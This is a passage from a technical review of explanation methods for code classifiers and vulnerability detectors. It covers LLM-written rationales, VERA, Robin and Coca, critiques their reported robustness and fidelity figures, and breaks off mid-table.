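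More explanation can also raise people's trust in a tool without making them agree with it more often. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants real changes to a Python project, each with an AI recommendation to accept or reject it. Participants saw the recommendation alone, with review comments, or with comments and highlighted code. Trust was highest with comments and highlights, at 3.99 out of 5, but agreement with the AI was highest with comments only, at 89.22%. Gao and colleagues suggest that more explanation may prompt people to question the recommendation more often.

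The highlights were meant to mark the code that most influenced the AI's decision, but the language model selected them when prompted to explain its earlier review. They are therefore not attributions, and the highlighted code may not have influenced the recommendation.

In an unpublished experiment, master's students looked for vulnerabilities in code that was either plain or highlighted using attributions from LEMNA or a gradient method. Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) analyse the students' 263 written comments in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, but they test whether language models can categorise the comments, not whether the highlights helped.

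No published experiment seems to have given reviewers manipulated or unstable explanations of code. A simple experiment would show every reviewer the same flawed function and the same alarm, with lines 3, 6 and 9 marked for one group, lines 8, 10 and 11 marked for another, and no lines marked for a control group. The experimenters would count how many people in each group found the flaw and how many repaired it correctly. The harms described above are plausible, but without such a test nobody knows how common they are.

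### Explanations written by language models

Many reviewers now read a written explanation instead of highlighted tokens. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 227 studies published between January 2020 and June 2025, 106 of them from 2024. Its definition of a large language model includes smaller models such as CodeBERT, which people mostly use to produce labels, so not all of the systems studied write explanations.

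An explainer calculates an attribution from the classifier itself, whereas a written rationale is more text from the same model that gave the verdict. No calculation ties that text to what produced the verdict. The rationale may describe the flaw correctly even if the model reached its verdict by recognising a familiar pattern.

Attributions and rationales also fail in different ways. An attribution can only rank parts of the code, whereas a rationale can contain the claim that a particular call overruns a buffer, or describe a check that does not exist. Such claims make a rationale more persuasive, but also easier to test, because a reader can compare each one with the code.

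*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled a function as vulnerable but wrongly attributed the flaw to a call to `sprintf`. The flaw was in a call to `strncpy`, which the model described as good practice. A developer who trusted this explanation would repair the wrong statement.

Lu and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, to see how common this is. They used 114 real vulnerabilities, each with its flawed and patched code. One prompt supplied only the code and its context, and the other also named the type of weakness to look for. GPT-5 then compared each stated cause with a reference that people had checked. People also checked a sample of GPT-5's judgements and found that 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances were wrong.

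Across both prompts, 30.3% of the correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation. Naming the weakness in the prompt lowered the share from 34.6% to 26.1%. The models gave 2,394 correct verdicts but saw flawed code only 2,280 times, so these verdicts must include some patched functions that a model correctly called safe. The share may therefore be different for code correctly flagged as flawed, which is what a reviewer would want to know.

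The models also often failed to both identify a flaw and handle the patched version correctly. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 did both for fewer than 30% of the pairs of flawed and patched code. A developer who asks such a model whether a patch works should therefore expect unreliable answers.

Lu and colleagues then tested the effect of meaning-preserving edits on 100 small programs from the Juliet test suite, 20 for each of five weakness types. They removed comments and names that gave away the answer, then applied edits such as renaming variables and inserting dead code, without changing the lines that contained the flaw. They compiled every edited program and had two people check that its meaning was the same.

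Their main score is a reasoning F1. It counts a flawed program as a success only if both the verdict and the stated cause are right, so a correct alarm with the wrong cause counts as a miss. These are the scores for some of the models and the average for all ten, in percent:

| Model | Code only: before | Code only: after | Weakness named: before | Weakness named: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5 | 11.9 | 67.3 | 47.1 |
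| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Grok-4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| Average of all ten | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

Lu and colleagues report that scores dropped by an average of 26.7% with the plain prompt and 14.5% when the prompt named the weakness, but these figures are percentage points. Relative to their original scores, the models lost half and just under a quarter, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4 improved in one condition because it found many more of the flaws, although its precision fell.

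The score also falls when an edit changes the verdict, so it doesn't measure explanation robustness alone. Juliet is also public, so the models may have seen the original programs in training, and part of the drop may occur because the edited versions are less familiar.

All ten models are much less capable than those available in December 2026. In an exploratory test, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which can look up other parts of a project, reached reasoning F1 scores of 78.5% and 81.4%. Lu and colleagues give no results for agents on edited programs.

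### Making a model's steps checkable

Lu and colleagues also trained models to write their reasoning as a graph that links each step to the earlier steps it depends on. On a separate set of real code, one small model trained this way, Qwen3-8B, reached a reasoning F1 of 71.0% with the plain prompt, compared with 64.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on written reasoning. The training rewards the model for matching a known cause, but nobody knows the cause in advance when reviewing new code.

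VERA, which Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, introduced in October 2026, checks an explanation without knowing the right answer. It treats a memory flaw as a forbidden sequence of states. A piece of memory can be allocated and then freed, and using it after that is a flaw called use-after-free. Instead of free text, the model fills in a record with four parts:

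1. the relevant pointers and memory operations
2. the changes of state along each path through the code
3. a judgement for each type of weakness
4. the verdict

In the paper's example, a function looks up a cache entry and calls `cache_remove`, which only deletes the entry's key from an index. The function then lowers the entry's reference count. If the count reaches zero, it frees the entry and its name, then passes the freed name to a logging call. An outdated comment suggests that `cache_remove` already removes the entry. The model relied on the comment and reported a use-after-free where the function lowers the reference count. Its verdict was right, but a developer who followed the explanation would leave the faulty logging call in place. A second language model, asked to judge the free-text explanation, missed the error.

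VERA can find the error because each claim has its own field in the record. Parsing the source shows that the record omits the real `free` operations and the later use of the name. Another check finds no code to support the claim that `cache_remove` frees anything.

Hu, Ahir and colleagues tested the eight checks by planting known errors in records written by Claude Sonnet 5. The ranges below cover five types of weakness and, for checks done by a language model, three models.

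| What VERA checks | Method | Planted errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record lists all relevant variables and operations | parser | 53–68% | 0% |
| No claim rests on outside assumptions | language model | 20–100% | 0–14% |
| The trace uses only declared paths | rules | 100% | 0% |
| No claim relies on code that cannot run | parser | 44–91% | 0% |
| The trace leaves out no operations | rules | 59–71% | 0% |
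| State changes follow from the operations | rules | 100% | 1–5% |
| Pointers to the same memory share a state | language model | 17–100% | 1–25% |
| The verdict follows from the trace | rules and language model | 100% | 0–2% |

The paper's text gives 91.5% for omitted operations, which disagrees with its detailed results. The perfect scores also mean less than they seem to, because the planted errors closely match what the rules detect. The check on outside assumptions is among the weakest, although such assumptions are common. In an audit of free-text explanations from four recent models, 19% to 34% contained claims that nobody could verify from the code provided, such as what a called function does.

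Hu, Ahir and colleagues then ran VERA on records from six models for 851 pairs of flawed and repaired functions. Errors were about as common in records with correct verdicts as in those with wrong ones. The last check, for instance, failed for 64% of correct verdicts and 59% of incorrect ones. The paper suggests that analysts use VERA to filter out bad reports, but rejecting every record with an error would discard at least 64% of the correct verdicts. VERA seems more useful for showing a reviewer which claim to check first.

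The paper's main result is that a language model judging free-text explanations misses 87% of the reasoning errors that VERA finds. This comparison is weak because the judge assessed a model's free-text explanation, while VERA checked a structured record that the same model wrote separately. An error in the record may not appear in the free text, and filling in an unfamiliar format may itself cause errors.

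VERA currently covers five types of C and C++ weakness. It examines only a slice of the program, so it can't determine whether claims about functions outside that slice are true. It also has less to check when a model writes a sparse record, and one of the six models failed to produce a readable record in 25.4% of attempts. Even a flawless record shows only that the explanation is consistent with the code and with itself, and the model may have reached its verdict in some other way.

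Hu, Ahir and colleagues did not test VERA with human reviewers or compare a model's records before and after an edit that preserves the code's meaning. The format would make that comparison easy, since renaming a variable should change only the names in the record.

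## Robin: training an explainer to give the same answer for equivalent programs

The explainer that found only one shared feature in the two versions of the string-comparison program analyses each program separately. Li and colleagues' alternative, Robin, is a neural network trained on many programs, with a penalty for marking different features in a program and its edited copy. For DL-CAIS, the authorship classifier, the average Jaccard overlap between the two sets of marked features was 0.93 with Robin and 0.37 with the older explainer. For TBCNN, which recognises programming exercises, it was 0.53 with Robin and 0.39 with the older explainer. But most of this gain remains without the penalty, and other results raise doubts about what the network has learned to mark.

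### Learning to select features

Robin builds on L2X, a method from *Learning to Explain* (2018) that trains two networks together. The selector reads an input and picks k of its features. The predictor receives only those features, with zeros in place of the rest, and tries to reproduce the label that the original classifier gave the complete input. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) writes the objective essentially as

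maximise E[log g(V(x) ⊙ x, y)]

Here V(x) is the selector's list of ones and zeros, ⊙ multiplies it by the features element by element, y is a label drawn from the classifier's output, and g is the probability the predictor gives y. If the predictor does well, the selected features presumably contain most of what the classifier needed.

Several selections of features often work equally well. *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds a third network, which receives only the features that the selector left out, and trains the selector to make this network fail. If either of two lines is enough to make a function look vulnerable, a selector that picks only one leaves the other for the third network, so the selector does better by picking both.

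Robin has the same three networks. Li and colleagues call the selector an interpreter (an explainer in this report) and the other two networks approximators. One approximator, Aₛ, classifies programs from the selected features, and the other, Aᵤ, from the unselected ones. Robin adds a set of edited programs, a penalty on changed explanations and a final round of training on mixtures of programs.

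### Making the edited copies

Robin first lists each training program's coding-style attributes, which cover layout, names, syntax and semantics. One attribute is whether the program declares variables globally. Robin picks four attributes at random and changes each to an equivalent alternative, such as removing the global declaration. It repeats this to produce several copies, then discards any copy that the classifier labels differently from the original.

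That filter probably matters more for DL-CAIS than for TBCNN. DL-CAIS identifies authors by their coding style, which the edits change, so the copies that keep their label may come mostly from programs whose predictions were unusually stable.

Robin chooses its edits at random instead of searching for the one that disturbs the explanation most. Li and colleagues describe this as adversarial training, but it gives no particular protection against someone who searches for that edit.

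### Two alternating steps

The explainer reuses the part of the classifier that turns a program into a vector. A new final layer then gives every feature a score, and the k features with the highest scores form the explanation. Each approximator has the classifier's full architecture. Training alternates between two steps until the networks converge:

1. Keep the explainer fixed and train the approximators to minimise Lₛ + Lᵤ.
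2. Keep the approximators fixed and train the explainer to minimise Lₛ − Lᵤ + L_diff.

Lₛ and Lᵤ are the cross-entropy losses of the two approximators. For one program, the cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the approximator gives to the correct label, so it is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 1.61 when it is 0.2. In step 1, both approximators learn to classify as well as they can from the features they receive. In step 2, the explainer learns to give the useful features to Aₛ and keep them from Aᵤ.

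L_diff is the penalty on changed explanations. Robin runs the explainer on a program x and on its edited copy x′, using the same weights both times, and calculates

L_diff = 1 − average of |E(x) ∩ E(x′)| / |E(x) ∪ E(x′)|

where E(x) is the set of selected features and the average covers all pairs of programs and copies. If a program has two copies, and the explainer selects the same ten features for one and eight of the ten for the other, the overlaps are 1 and 8/12. The average is 0.83 and L_diff is 0.17.

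The formula gives all three losses the same weight, although their ranges differ. L_diff is at most 1, whereas a network that gives all 204 authors the same probability has a cross-entropy of ln 204, or about 5.3. Training the explainer can therefore reduce the total loss more by improving Aₛ's predictions or worsening Aᵤ's than by keeping the explainer's selection stable. This may be one reason why the penalty had little effect.

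The choice of labels for training the approximators also matters. L2X and the method of Liang and colleagues use the original classifier's outputs. Li and colleagues refer only to "the labels", which in their notation are those in the training set. If the approximators are trained on those, they learn to recognise authors or exercises rather than imitate the classifier, and the explainer may select features that are useful for the task but ignored by the classifier.

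Liang and colleagues took two precautions against this. First, they gave the explainer the classifier's output as an extra input. On film reviews, the selected words alone led the classifier to its original label in 98.48% of cases with this input and 92.47% without it. Second, they randomised the model to check that the explanations changed, and found a correlation of only 9.39% between the old and new selections. Robin's explainer does not receive the classifier's output, and Li and colleagues report no test with a randomised classifier.

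### How to train on a set overlap

Gradient descent needs a loss that changes gradually with the network's weights. The Jaccard overlap changes in jumps because it counts whole features. A slight change in one feature's score usually leaves the top ten the same, but occasionally swaps one feature for another. Li and colleagues define L_diff only for sets, so training a network with it requires a continuous substitute.

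L2X and the method of Liang and colleagues face the same problem when they select features, and both use an approximation called the Gumbel-softmax trick. Let zⱼ be the explainer's score for feature j. The method makes k random draws. In each draw l, it adds random noise ξ to the logarithm of every score, divides by a temperature τ and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. Each feature then keeps its highest weight from the k draws:

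vⱼ = max over l of exp((log zⱼ + ξⱼˡ)/τ) / Σᵢ exp((log zᵢ + ξᵢˡ)/τ)

When the temperature τ is low, each draw gives nearly all the weight to one feature, so the entries of v are close to 0 or 1. Raising τ spreads out the weights and makes the gradients smoother. Liang and colleagues used τ = 0.5.

With weights like these, one possible substitute for the Jaccard overlap is Σ min(vⱼ, v′ⱼ) / Σ max(vⱼ, v′ⱼ). Suppose four features have weights (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1) in the original program and (0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.1) in the copy. The weighted overlap is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. If the second feature's weight in the copy rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the weighted overlap rises to 0.64. The ordinary Jaccard overlap stays at 0.33, because the top-two lists still share one feature out of three, so it provides no gradient for training the network.

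The noise is needed only during training. Afterwards the explainer can take the k highest scores, so it gives the same answer every time it runs on the same program. LIME and LEMNA can give different answers from run to run, which partly explains why they do worse in the comparisons below.

### Mixing programs

The last stage uses mixup, a technique for training networks on weighted averages of examples. Robin takes the feature vector x of one training program and the feature vector x′ of an edited copy of another, and combines both the vectors and their labels:

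x_mix = λx + (1 − λ)x′
y_mix = λy + (1 − λ)y′

The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a beta distribution. With λ = 0.7, mixing a sorting program with a program that finds primes would produce a vector labelled 70% sorting and 30% primes. No real program corresponds to this vector, and nobody knows which of its features are important, so the explainer is trained on classification error. It selects features from the mixture, and the approximators, which stay fixed during this stage, classify them.

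Robin's mixup stage rarely mixes a program with its own edited copies, because it picks the second program at random from the whole training set. For TBCNN, that set contains 31,200 programs, so the chance of mixing a program with its own copy is 1 in 31,200. In most mixtures, the two programs solve different exercises. Mixup probably makes the explainer smoother in general without teaching it much about equivalent programs.

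### How stable the explanations became

Li and colleagues compared Robin with LIME, LEMNA, the method of Zou and colleagues, and a random choice of features. Each explanation had ten features. DL-CAIS has about 800 features to choose from and TBCNN about 200, so chance overlap is negligible. These are the average Jaccard overlaps between the explanations of test programs and their edited copies:

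| Explainer | DL-CAIS | TBCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0121 | 0.0348 |
| LEMNA | 0.0157 | 0.0475 |
| LIME | 0.0592 | 0.0962 |
| Zou and colleagues | 0.3681 | 0.3852 |
| Robin | 0.9275 | 0.5269 |

Two lists of ten features with an overlap of 0.9275 share about 9.6 features. An overlap of 0.5269 corresponds to about 6.9, so roughly three of Robin's ten features change on TBCNN after a harmless edit. The method of Zou and colleagues keeps between five and six on both classifiers.

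Li and colleagues summarise these results as "15.87x higher robustness", which is the average of six ratios, one for each of the three competing explainers on each classifier: 15.7, 59.1, 2.5, 5.5, 11.1 and 1.4. The 59.1 comes from LEMNA on DL-CAIS, where LEMNA did hardly better than random choice, and dividing by its near-zero score produces a large ratio whatever the numerator. Without it, the average falls to 7.2. The ratios against the method of Zou and colleagues, 2.5 and 1.4, are more informative because that method is the only competitor clearly above chance.

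Robin's speed advantage on DL-CAIS also holds on TBCNN, where it took 0.4 seconds per program, compared with 44 for LEMNA, 111 for LIME and 243 for the method of Zou and colleagues. These times exclude training.

### Where the improvement comes from

Li and colleagues retrained Robin without L_diff, without mixup, and without either:

| Version | DL-CAIS | TBCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.9275 | 0.5269 |
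| Without L_diff | 0.9181 | 0.5194 |
| Without mixup | 0.9174 | 0.5025 |
| Without either | 0.9073 | 0.4931 |

They conclude that both parts matter, but each helps only a little. Together the parts add 0.02 on DL-CAIS and 0.03 on TBCNN, which is about 0.1 and 0.3 of a feature in a list of ten. The version with neither part, which is essentially the earlier design of Liang and colleagues applied to code, keeps 96% of Robin's lead over the method of Zou and colleagues on DL-CAIS and 76% on TBCNN.

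The results for longer explanations of DL-CAIS look similar. As the number of selected features increases from 10 to 50, the overlap falls from 0.9275 to 0.8835 for the complete version and from 0.9073 to 0.8640 for the version with neither part. Li and colleagues suggest that the explainer has more trouble recognising features that contribute less.

The remaining gain most likely comes from using one network, with no random sampling, to explain every program. Hu and colleagues' results support this, since PGExplainer, another shared explainer, had the highest overlap after renaming. Liang and colleagues found something similar when they measured how far adversarial changes to images of handwritten digits moved the feature scores. L2X, a shared explainer with no robustness penalty, had a sensitivity of 6.9%, compared with 62.6% for LIME and 87.2% for SHAP. However, sharing a network doesn't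 guarantee stability, since CXPlain also trains one explainer for all inputs and scored 91.8% in the same test.

This suggests starting with a plain trained explainer and adding the edited copies only if they help. The penalty may also be worth retrying with a larger weight.

### Two measures of fidelity

A stable explanation is useful only if it marks features that the classifier relies on. Li and colleagues test this with two measures, both of which keep the selected features and remove everything else:

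- **FS-M** is the share of test programs for which the original classifier, given only the selected features, still predicts the label it gave the complete program.
- **FS-A** is the share for which a new approximator, trained on selected features, predicts that label.

FS-M tests the actual classifier, but on nearly empty inputs that it never saw in training. FS-A avoids that problem by testing a different network, which may use the features in a different way. The results, in percent, were:

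| Explainer | FS-M, DL-CAIS | FS-M, TBCNN | FS-A, DL-CAIS | FS-A, TBCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.96 | 10.29 | 2.45 | 9.23 |
| LEMNA | 0.49 | 5.48 | 1.96 | 8.27 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 7.98 | 3.43 | 10.67 |
| Zou and colleagues | 33.33 | 18.75 | 69.60 | 31.63 |
| Robin | 13.73 | 20.67 | 92.65 | 83.65 |

Robin has by far the best FS-A on both classifiers. On FS-M, it is well behind the method of Zou and colleagues on DL-CAIS and only slightly ahead on TBCNN. The reported average of "6.11% higher fidelity" on the classifier is in percentage points. It combines a 19.6-point deficit on DL-CAIS with large leads over LIME and LEMNA, which did worse than random choice on this measure.

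Some of the differences amount to only a few programs. Every DL-CAIS figure in the table is a multiple of 1/204, so the results appear to come from a single test set of 204 programs, even though Li and colleagues used eightfold cross-validation. If so, Robin's FS-M of 13.73% corresponds to 28 programs, and it falls to 25 without L_diff and mixup, a difference that another training run could easily reverse. FS-A falls from 189 programs to 179, which is better but still not strong evidence that the two parts help. The TBCNN figures are all multiples of 1/1,040, which suggests that Li and colleagues used a tenth of their 10,400 test programs. The method of Zou and colleagues takes 243 seconds per program, so it would have needed 29 days for all 10,400.

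### The same classifier with different layers

Besides the convolutional version of DL-CAIS, Li and colleagues built one with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers. Both are about as accurate as the recurrent original, but Robin's results differ greatly between the three:

| Layers | Overlap, Robin | Overlap, Zou | FS-M, Robin | FS-M, Zou | FS-A, Robin | FS-A, Zou |
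|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.9275 | 0.3681 | 13.73% | 33.33% | 92.65% | 69.60% |
| Convolutional | 0.4922 | 0.3812 | 40.69% | 40.50% | 99.51% | 54.90% |
| MLP | 0.3298 | 0.3059 | 63.24% | 20.09% | 97.06% | 17.65% |

On the MLP version, Robin's overlap is only 8% higher than that of Zou and colleagues' method. The published average for these two new versions, "10.05x higher robustness", hides this because it again includes ratios with LEMNA's near-zero scores in the denominator. There may also be an error in the data, since LIME and LEMNA both sample at random, yet have the same overlaps on the recurrent and MLP versions to four decimal places.

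In the table, Robin's overlap also falls as its FS-M rises, though three versions of one classifier are too few to establish a trade-off. Still, the explanations were most stable on the version where the selected features were worst at reproducing the classifier's prediction, so the score of 0.93 is weak evidence that Robin found the right features.

### The selection itself can reveal the label

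Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that L2X can score well without explaining anything. They trained it to pick a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. The predictor received only that pixel, yet it identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits that well. The selector was identifying the digit itself and encoding it in the pixel's position, with one position for a 3, say, and another for a 7, and the predictor learned to decode it.

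Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the best solution for methods such as L2X when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and the method penalises selecting more features. The choice of a single feature is then enough to encode the label. Retraining a network on the selected features, as FS-A does, will not expose the problem, because the new network can learn the same encoding.

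Their test, EVAL-X, instead trains an evaluator on random subsets of features, keeping or removing each feature by coin toss. The coin tosses contain no information about the label, so the evaluator has no code to learn. Given L2X's single pixels, the evaluator was only 11.4% accurate, about as good as guessing. L2X's accuracy also fell under EVAL-X, from 75.0% to 54.0%, on chest X-rays where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. Two radiologists ranked the explanations of four methods on 50 X-rays, and L2X came last, with an average rank of 3.57.

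A selector trained jointly with its predictor can also omit features that determine which other features matter. For example, a vulnerability detector might check whether a program uses C or C++ strings and then look at different function calls in each case. The selector can leave out the string type because the calls it selects already reveal it. In Jethani and colleagues' artificial datasets, L2X selected the deciding feature only 24% to 62% of the time. Their alternative, REAL-X, selected it every time. REAL-X trains the predictor on random subsets of features so that the predictor can't learn to infer the answer from the selector's choices.

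Robin trains its explainer and approximators against each other's outputs, so its explainer could also learn to encode the label in its choice of features. There are about 3 × 10²² ways to choose ten features from 800, far more than are needed to identify one of 204 authors. An explainer that only encoded the label would select the same ten features for every program by the same author. The features selected for a program and its copies would overlap perfectly, because the robustness test keeps only copies whose label has not changed. FS-A would be close to 100%, but FS-M could be very low because the original classifier never learned the encoding.

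Robin's results on DL-CAIS, with an overlap of 0.93, an FS-A of 93% and an FS-M of 14%, fit this description. They would also fit an explainer that selects informative features, paired with a classifier that fails on inputs that are 99% empty. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Aᵤ gives Robin some protection, which L2X lacks, against an explainer that encodes the label in the positions it selects. If the selected positions reveal the label, so do the gaps among the remaining features. Aᵤ can then classify well too, which counts against the explainer in step 2. Liang and colleagues prove that this training encourages selections that are independent of the label, and their experiments support this. On film reviews, removing the third network raised FS-A slightly, from 98.70% to 99.33%, but lowered FS-M from 98.48% to 78.31%. This pattern would be expected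 if the explainer had started to encode the label in its selections.

The protection could be weaker for code. Ten missing features among 800 are harder to notice than ten features on their own, especially if many of a program's features are zero anyway. Liang and colleagues also report how well the classifier and a newly trained approximator predict the label from the unselected features. Li and colleagues do not report these scores, which would help to show whether Aᵤ worked as intended.

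An evaluator like that of Jethani and colleagues would give a more direct answer, but its training subsets would have to include some with very few features. If it kept each feature with probability ½, it would train on about 400 of DL-CAIS's 800 features at a time and almost never see an input with only ten.

### Nearly constant selections and unfamiliar edits

Robin's overlap could also be high because it marks nearly the same features in every program. The random baseline does not rule this out, because it draws new features each time, as its overlap of 0.01 shows. A better baseline would use one fixed list, such as the ten most informative features on average. Fan and colleagues' subtraction would also help, by comparing a program's explanation with those of other programs that have the same label. If two different programs by one author share nine of their ten marked features, we learn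 little about an edit's effect from an overlap of 0.93 between a program and its edited copy.

One example suggests that Robin's selections do depend on the program. Li and colleagues show a program that TBCNN assigned to an exercise they call "finding the number of factors". The five features that Robin marked involve remainders, division and counting, which suit that exercise. But the example also shows that sensible-looking marks can support a mistaken account of the code. Li and colleagues interpret the marks as showing that the program counts the integers that divide its input, but it actually counts the ways to write the input as a product. For 20 it prints 4 (20, 2 × 10, 4 × 5 and 2 × 2 × 5), although 20 has six divisors.

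Li and colleagues tested Robin on new programs but edited them with the same kinds of style change that they used in training, so familiarity with those edits may have raised its scores. Without L_diff and mixup, the parts of the training that use the edited copies, the overlap was still 0.9073 on DL-CAIS and 0.4931 on TBCNN. Familiarity can therefore have added at most about 0.02 and 0.03, respectively. The overlap may still be lower for very different edits, such as inserting dead code or splitting a function in two. Training on some kinds of edit and testing on others would show whether it is.

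### The retraining test

Li and colleagues also claim that Robin is "47.31% less affected by out-of-distribution examples" than LEMNA. To measure this, they repeat their comparison of the original classifier with a retrained one, but now remove the q features that an explainer ranks lowest. AD_q is the difference between how often the two classifiers still give the original label. The table shows its average over seven values of q, from one-eighth to seven-eighths of the features:

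| Explainer | DL-CAIS | TBCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0994 | 0.0173 |
| LEMNA | 0.1359 | 0.0507 |
| Robin | 0.1030 | 0.0150 |

Robin's average was 24% lower than LEMNA's on DL-CAIS and 70% lower on TBCNN, a mean reduction of 47.31%. But random choice did about as well as Robin, so a low score is not evidence of a good explanation. LEMNA's average on DL-CAIS was higher than Robin's only because of two values of q, 500 and 600. Over the other five values, LEMNA averaged 0.07 and Robin averaged 0.10.

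The test also removes too few features. After the largest removal, DL-CAIS still receives about 100, whereas Robin's explanations contain ten. Given only those ten features, the original classifier matched its own earlier labels 79 points less often than the approximator did.

Robin's design is a better argument for it on this point. Its explainer learns from approximators trained on partial programs, so unlike LIME and LEMNA, it never needs the classifier's scores for those programs.

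### Extensions and untested classifiers

The patent application *Sample-difference-based method and system for interpreting deep-learning model for code classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method closely related to Robin, with the same alternating training. Its priority date is December 2022, so it is a parallel design and not a later improvement. It also gives the networks importance scores, calculated by deleting features and recording how the classifier's confidence changes. This should tie the explainer more closely to the classifier, but it relies on programs with deleted features, which Robin avoids. The method also estimates which training programs contributed most to a prediction, which Li and colleagues list as something Robin cannot do.

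Robin's published tests cover recognising authors and exercises, but not detecting vulnerabilities. Neither of the tested tasks involves a flawed line, so the results do not measure how accurately Robin locates flaws, which matters most to a security reviewer. Li and colleagues also did not test graph-based classifiers or pre-trained models such as CodeT5 and CodeBERT, and they expect more complex architectures to pose difficulties.

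For a graph-based detector, L_diff would need a rule for matching the nodes of the two versions of a program, since an edit can add, remove or split statements. For a large language model, the main obstacle would be the computation needed to train an explainer and two approximators, each roughly the size of the classifier. The explainer also reuses the classifier's layers, so developers who can reach a model only through a company's interface could not use Robin in its present form.

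## Making the classifier robust so that its explanations improve

Robin trains an explainer but not the classifier, so it cannot help when an edit changes what the classifier relies on. Some researchers therefore train the classifier to represent a program and its edited copy in nearly the same way, hoping that this will improve the explanations from any explainer.

*Coca*, by Sicong Cao and colleagues (2024), is the fullest attempt to improve explanations of vulnerability detectors by making the detectors more robust. It combines a training method for graph-based detectors with a new explainer. The training is meant to remove the spurious correlations that show up in explanations of weakly robust detectors.

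### Training on edited copies

Cao and colleagues use six kinds of edit:

- rename functions and variables
- swap the operands of a logical expression
- swap two statements that do not depend on each other
- exchange `for` and `while` loops
- swap the two branches of an `if` statement and negate its condition
- replace a `switch` statement with `if` statements

They apply each edit with probability ½, so a program gets about three. The detector's GNN, with a small extra network on top, then turns every program i into a vector zᵢ. Contrastive learning trains these networks to place similar programs close together and dissimilar ones far apart. For a program and its edited copy c, the self-supervised loss is

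L_self = −log [exp(zᵢ·z_c / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ / τ)]

The sum covers every other program and copy in the batch. The constant τ, here 0.07, sets how sharply the loss changes with differences in similarity. Suppose a batch contains two programs and their copies. If a program's similarity to its own copy is 0.9 and its similarity to the other two items is 0.7, the fraction in the formula is 0.90 and the loss is 0.11. If an edit lowers the first similarity to 0.7, the fraction falls to ⅓ and the loss rises to 1.10.

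This loss needs no labels, but it pushes two vulnerable functions apart just as it would any other two programs. Cao and colleagues therefore add a supervised loss, which uses the labels to pull all vulnerable functions together:

L_sup = average over q of −log [exp(zᵢ·z_q / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ / τ)]

Here q runs over every item in the batch with the same label as i. The total loss is (1 − λ)L_self + λL_sup, where λ balances the two terms. After this stage they discard the small extra network, freeze the GNN and train a classifier on its vectors.

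They tested the method on 335,671 C and C++ functions from five public collections, of which 8.89% were vulnerable. These are the F1 scores in percent:

| Detector | Ordinary training | Self-supervised loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 31.98 | 26.90 | 35.86 |
| ReVeal | 34.59 | 29.03 | 38.14 |
| DeepWukong | 27.24 | 21.92 | 32.26 |

The combined method improved every detector, but even the best, ReVeal, had a precision of only 35.96%, so nearly two thirds of its alarms were false.

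It is less clear that the edited copies caused the gains. Training with the self-supervised loss alone, which uses only those copies, made all three detectors worse than ordinary training did. The gains appeared once training used labels, and Cao and colleagues did not test the supervised loss without edited copies. They suggest that later training on labels undoes the robustness that the self-supervised loss creates. But they freeze the GNN before that later training, so a simpler explanation is that a GNN trained without labels never learned what separates vulnerable code from safe code.

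### Explanations that are both sufficient and necessary

Coca's explainer looks for a small part of the program graph that passes two tests. The part should be sufficient, meaning that the detector gives the same label when it sees nothing else. It should also be necessary, meaning that the label changes when the part is missing. GNNExplainer tests only for sufficiency, and a variant called CF-GNNExplainer tests only for necessity. Coca minimises

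‖M‖₁ + ‖F‖₁ + αL_f + (1 − α)L_c

M and F hold the weights of the edges and node features, so the first two terms keep the explanation small. L_f penalises an explanation that is not sufficient and L_c one that is not necessary. Let p be the detector's probability of "vulnerable" for the marked part alone, and q the probability for everything else. With only two labels, the paper's formulas reduce to

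L_f = max(0, 1.5 − 2p)
L_c = max(0, 2q − 0.5)

The penalties are therefore zero when p is at least 0.75 and q is at most 0.25. α sets the trade-off between covering more of the relevant code (higher α) and keeping explanations short (lower α). Cao and colleagues set it to 0.5.

Suppose again that either of two statements in a function is enough to trigger the alarm. Marking one of them gives p = 0.9, say, so L_f is zero. But the other statement remains, so q is also 0.9 and L_c is 1.3. Marking both might lower q to 0.1, which removes the penalty. For GNNExplainer, the two statements are equally good answers, so it may switch between them after a renaming, whereas Coca's loss favours marking both every time. This could make Coca's explanations more robust, although the paper presents it only as a way to make them complete and concise.

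The objective needs rescaling to work. As printed, the weighted penalties can never exceed 1.5 in total, while each fully kept edge adds a separate penalty of 1, so the best explanation could never contain two whole edges. The software presumably gives the size terms a smaller weight.

### How much closer the marks came to the flaw

For the explanations, Cao and colleagues used 10,000 correctly detected functions from D2A, a dataset that lists the statements involved in each flaw. They measured the Jaccard overlap between those statements and the marked ones, averaged over functions (MIoU). P2IM is a program reduction method, and IVDetect applies GNNExplainer to its own detector. The results, in percent, were:

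| Explainer | Detector | Ordinary training | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
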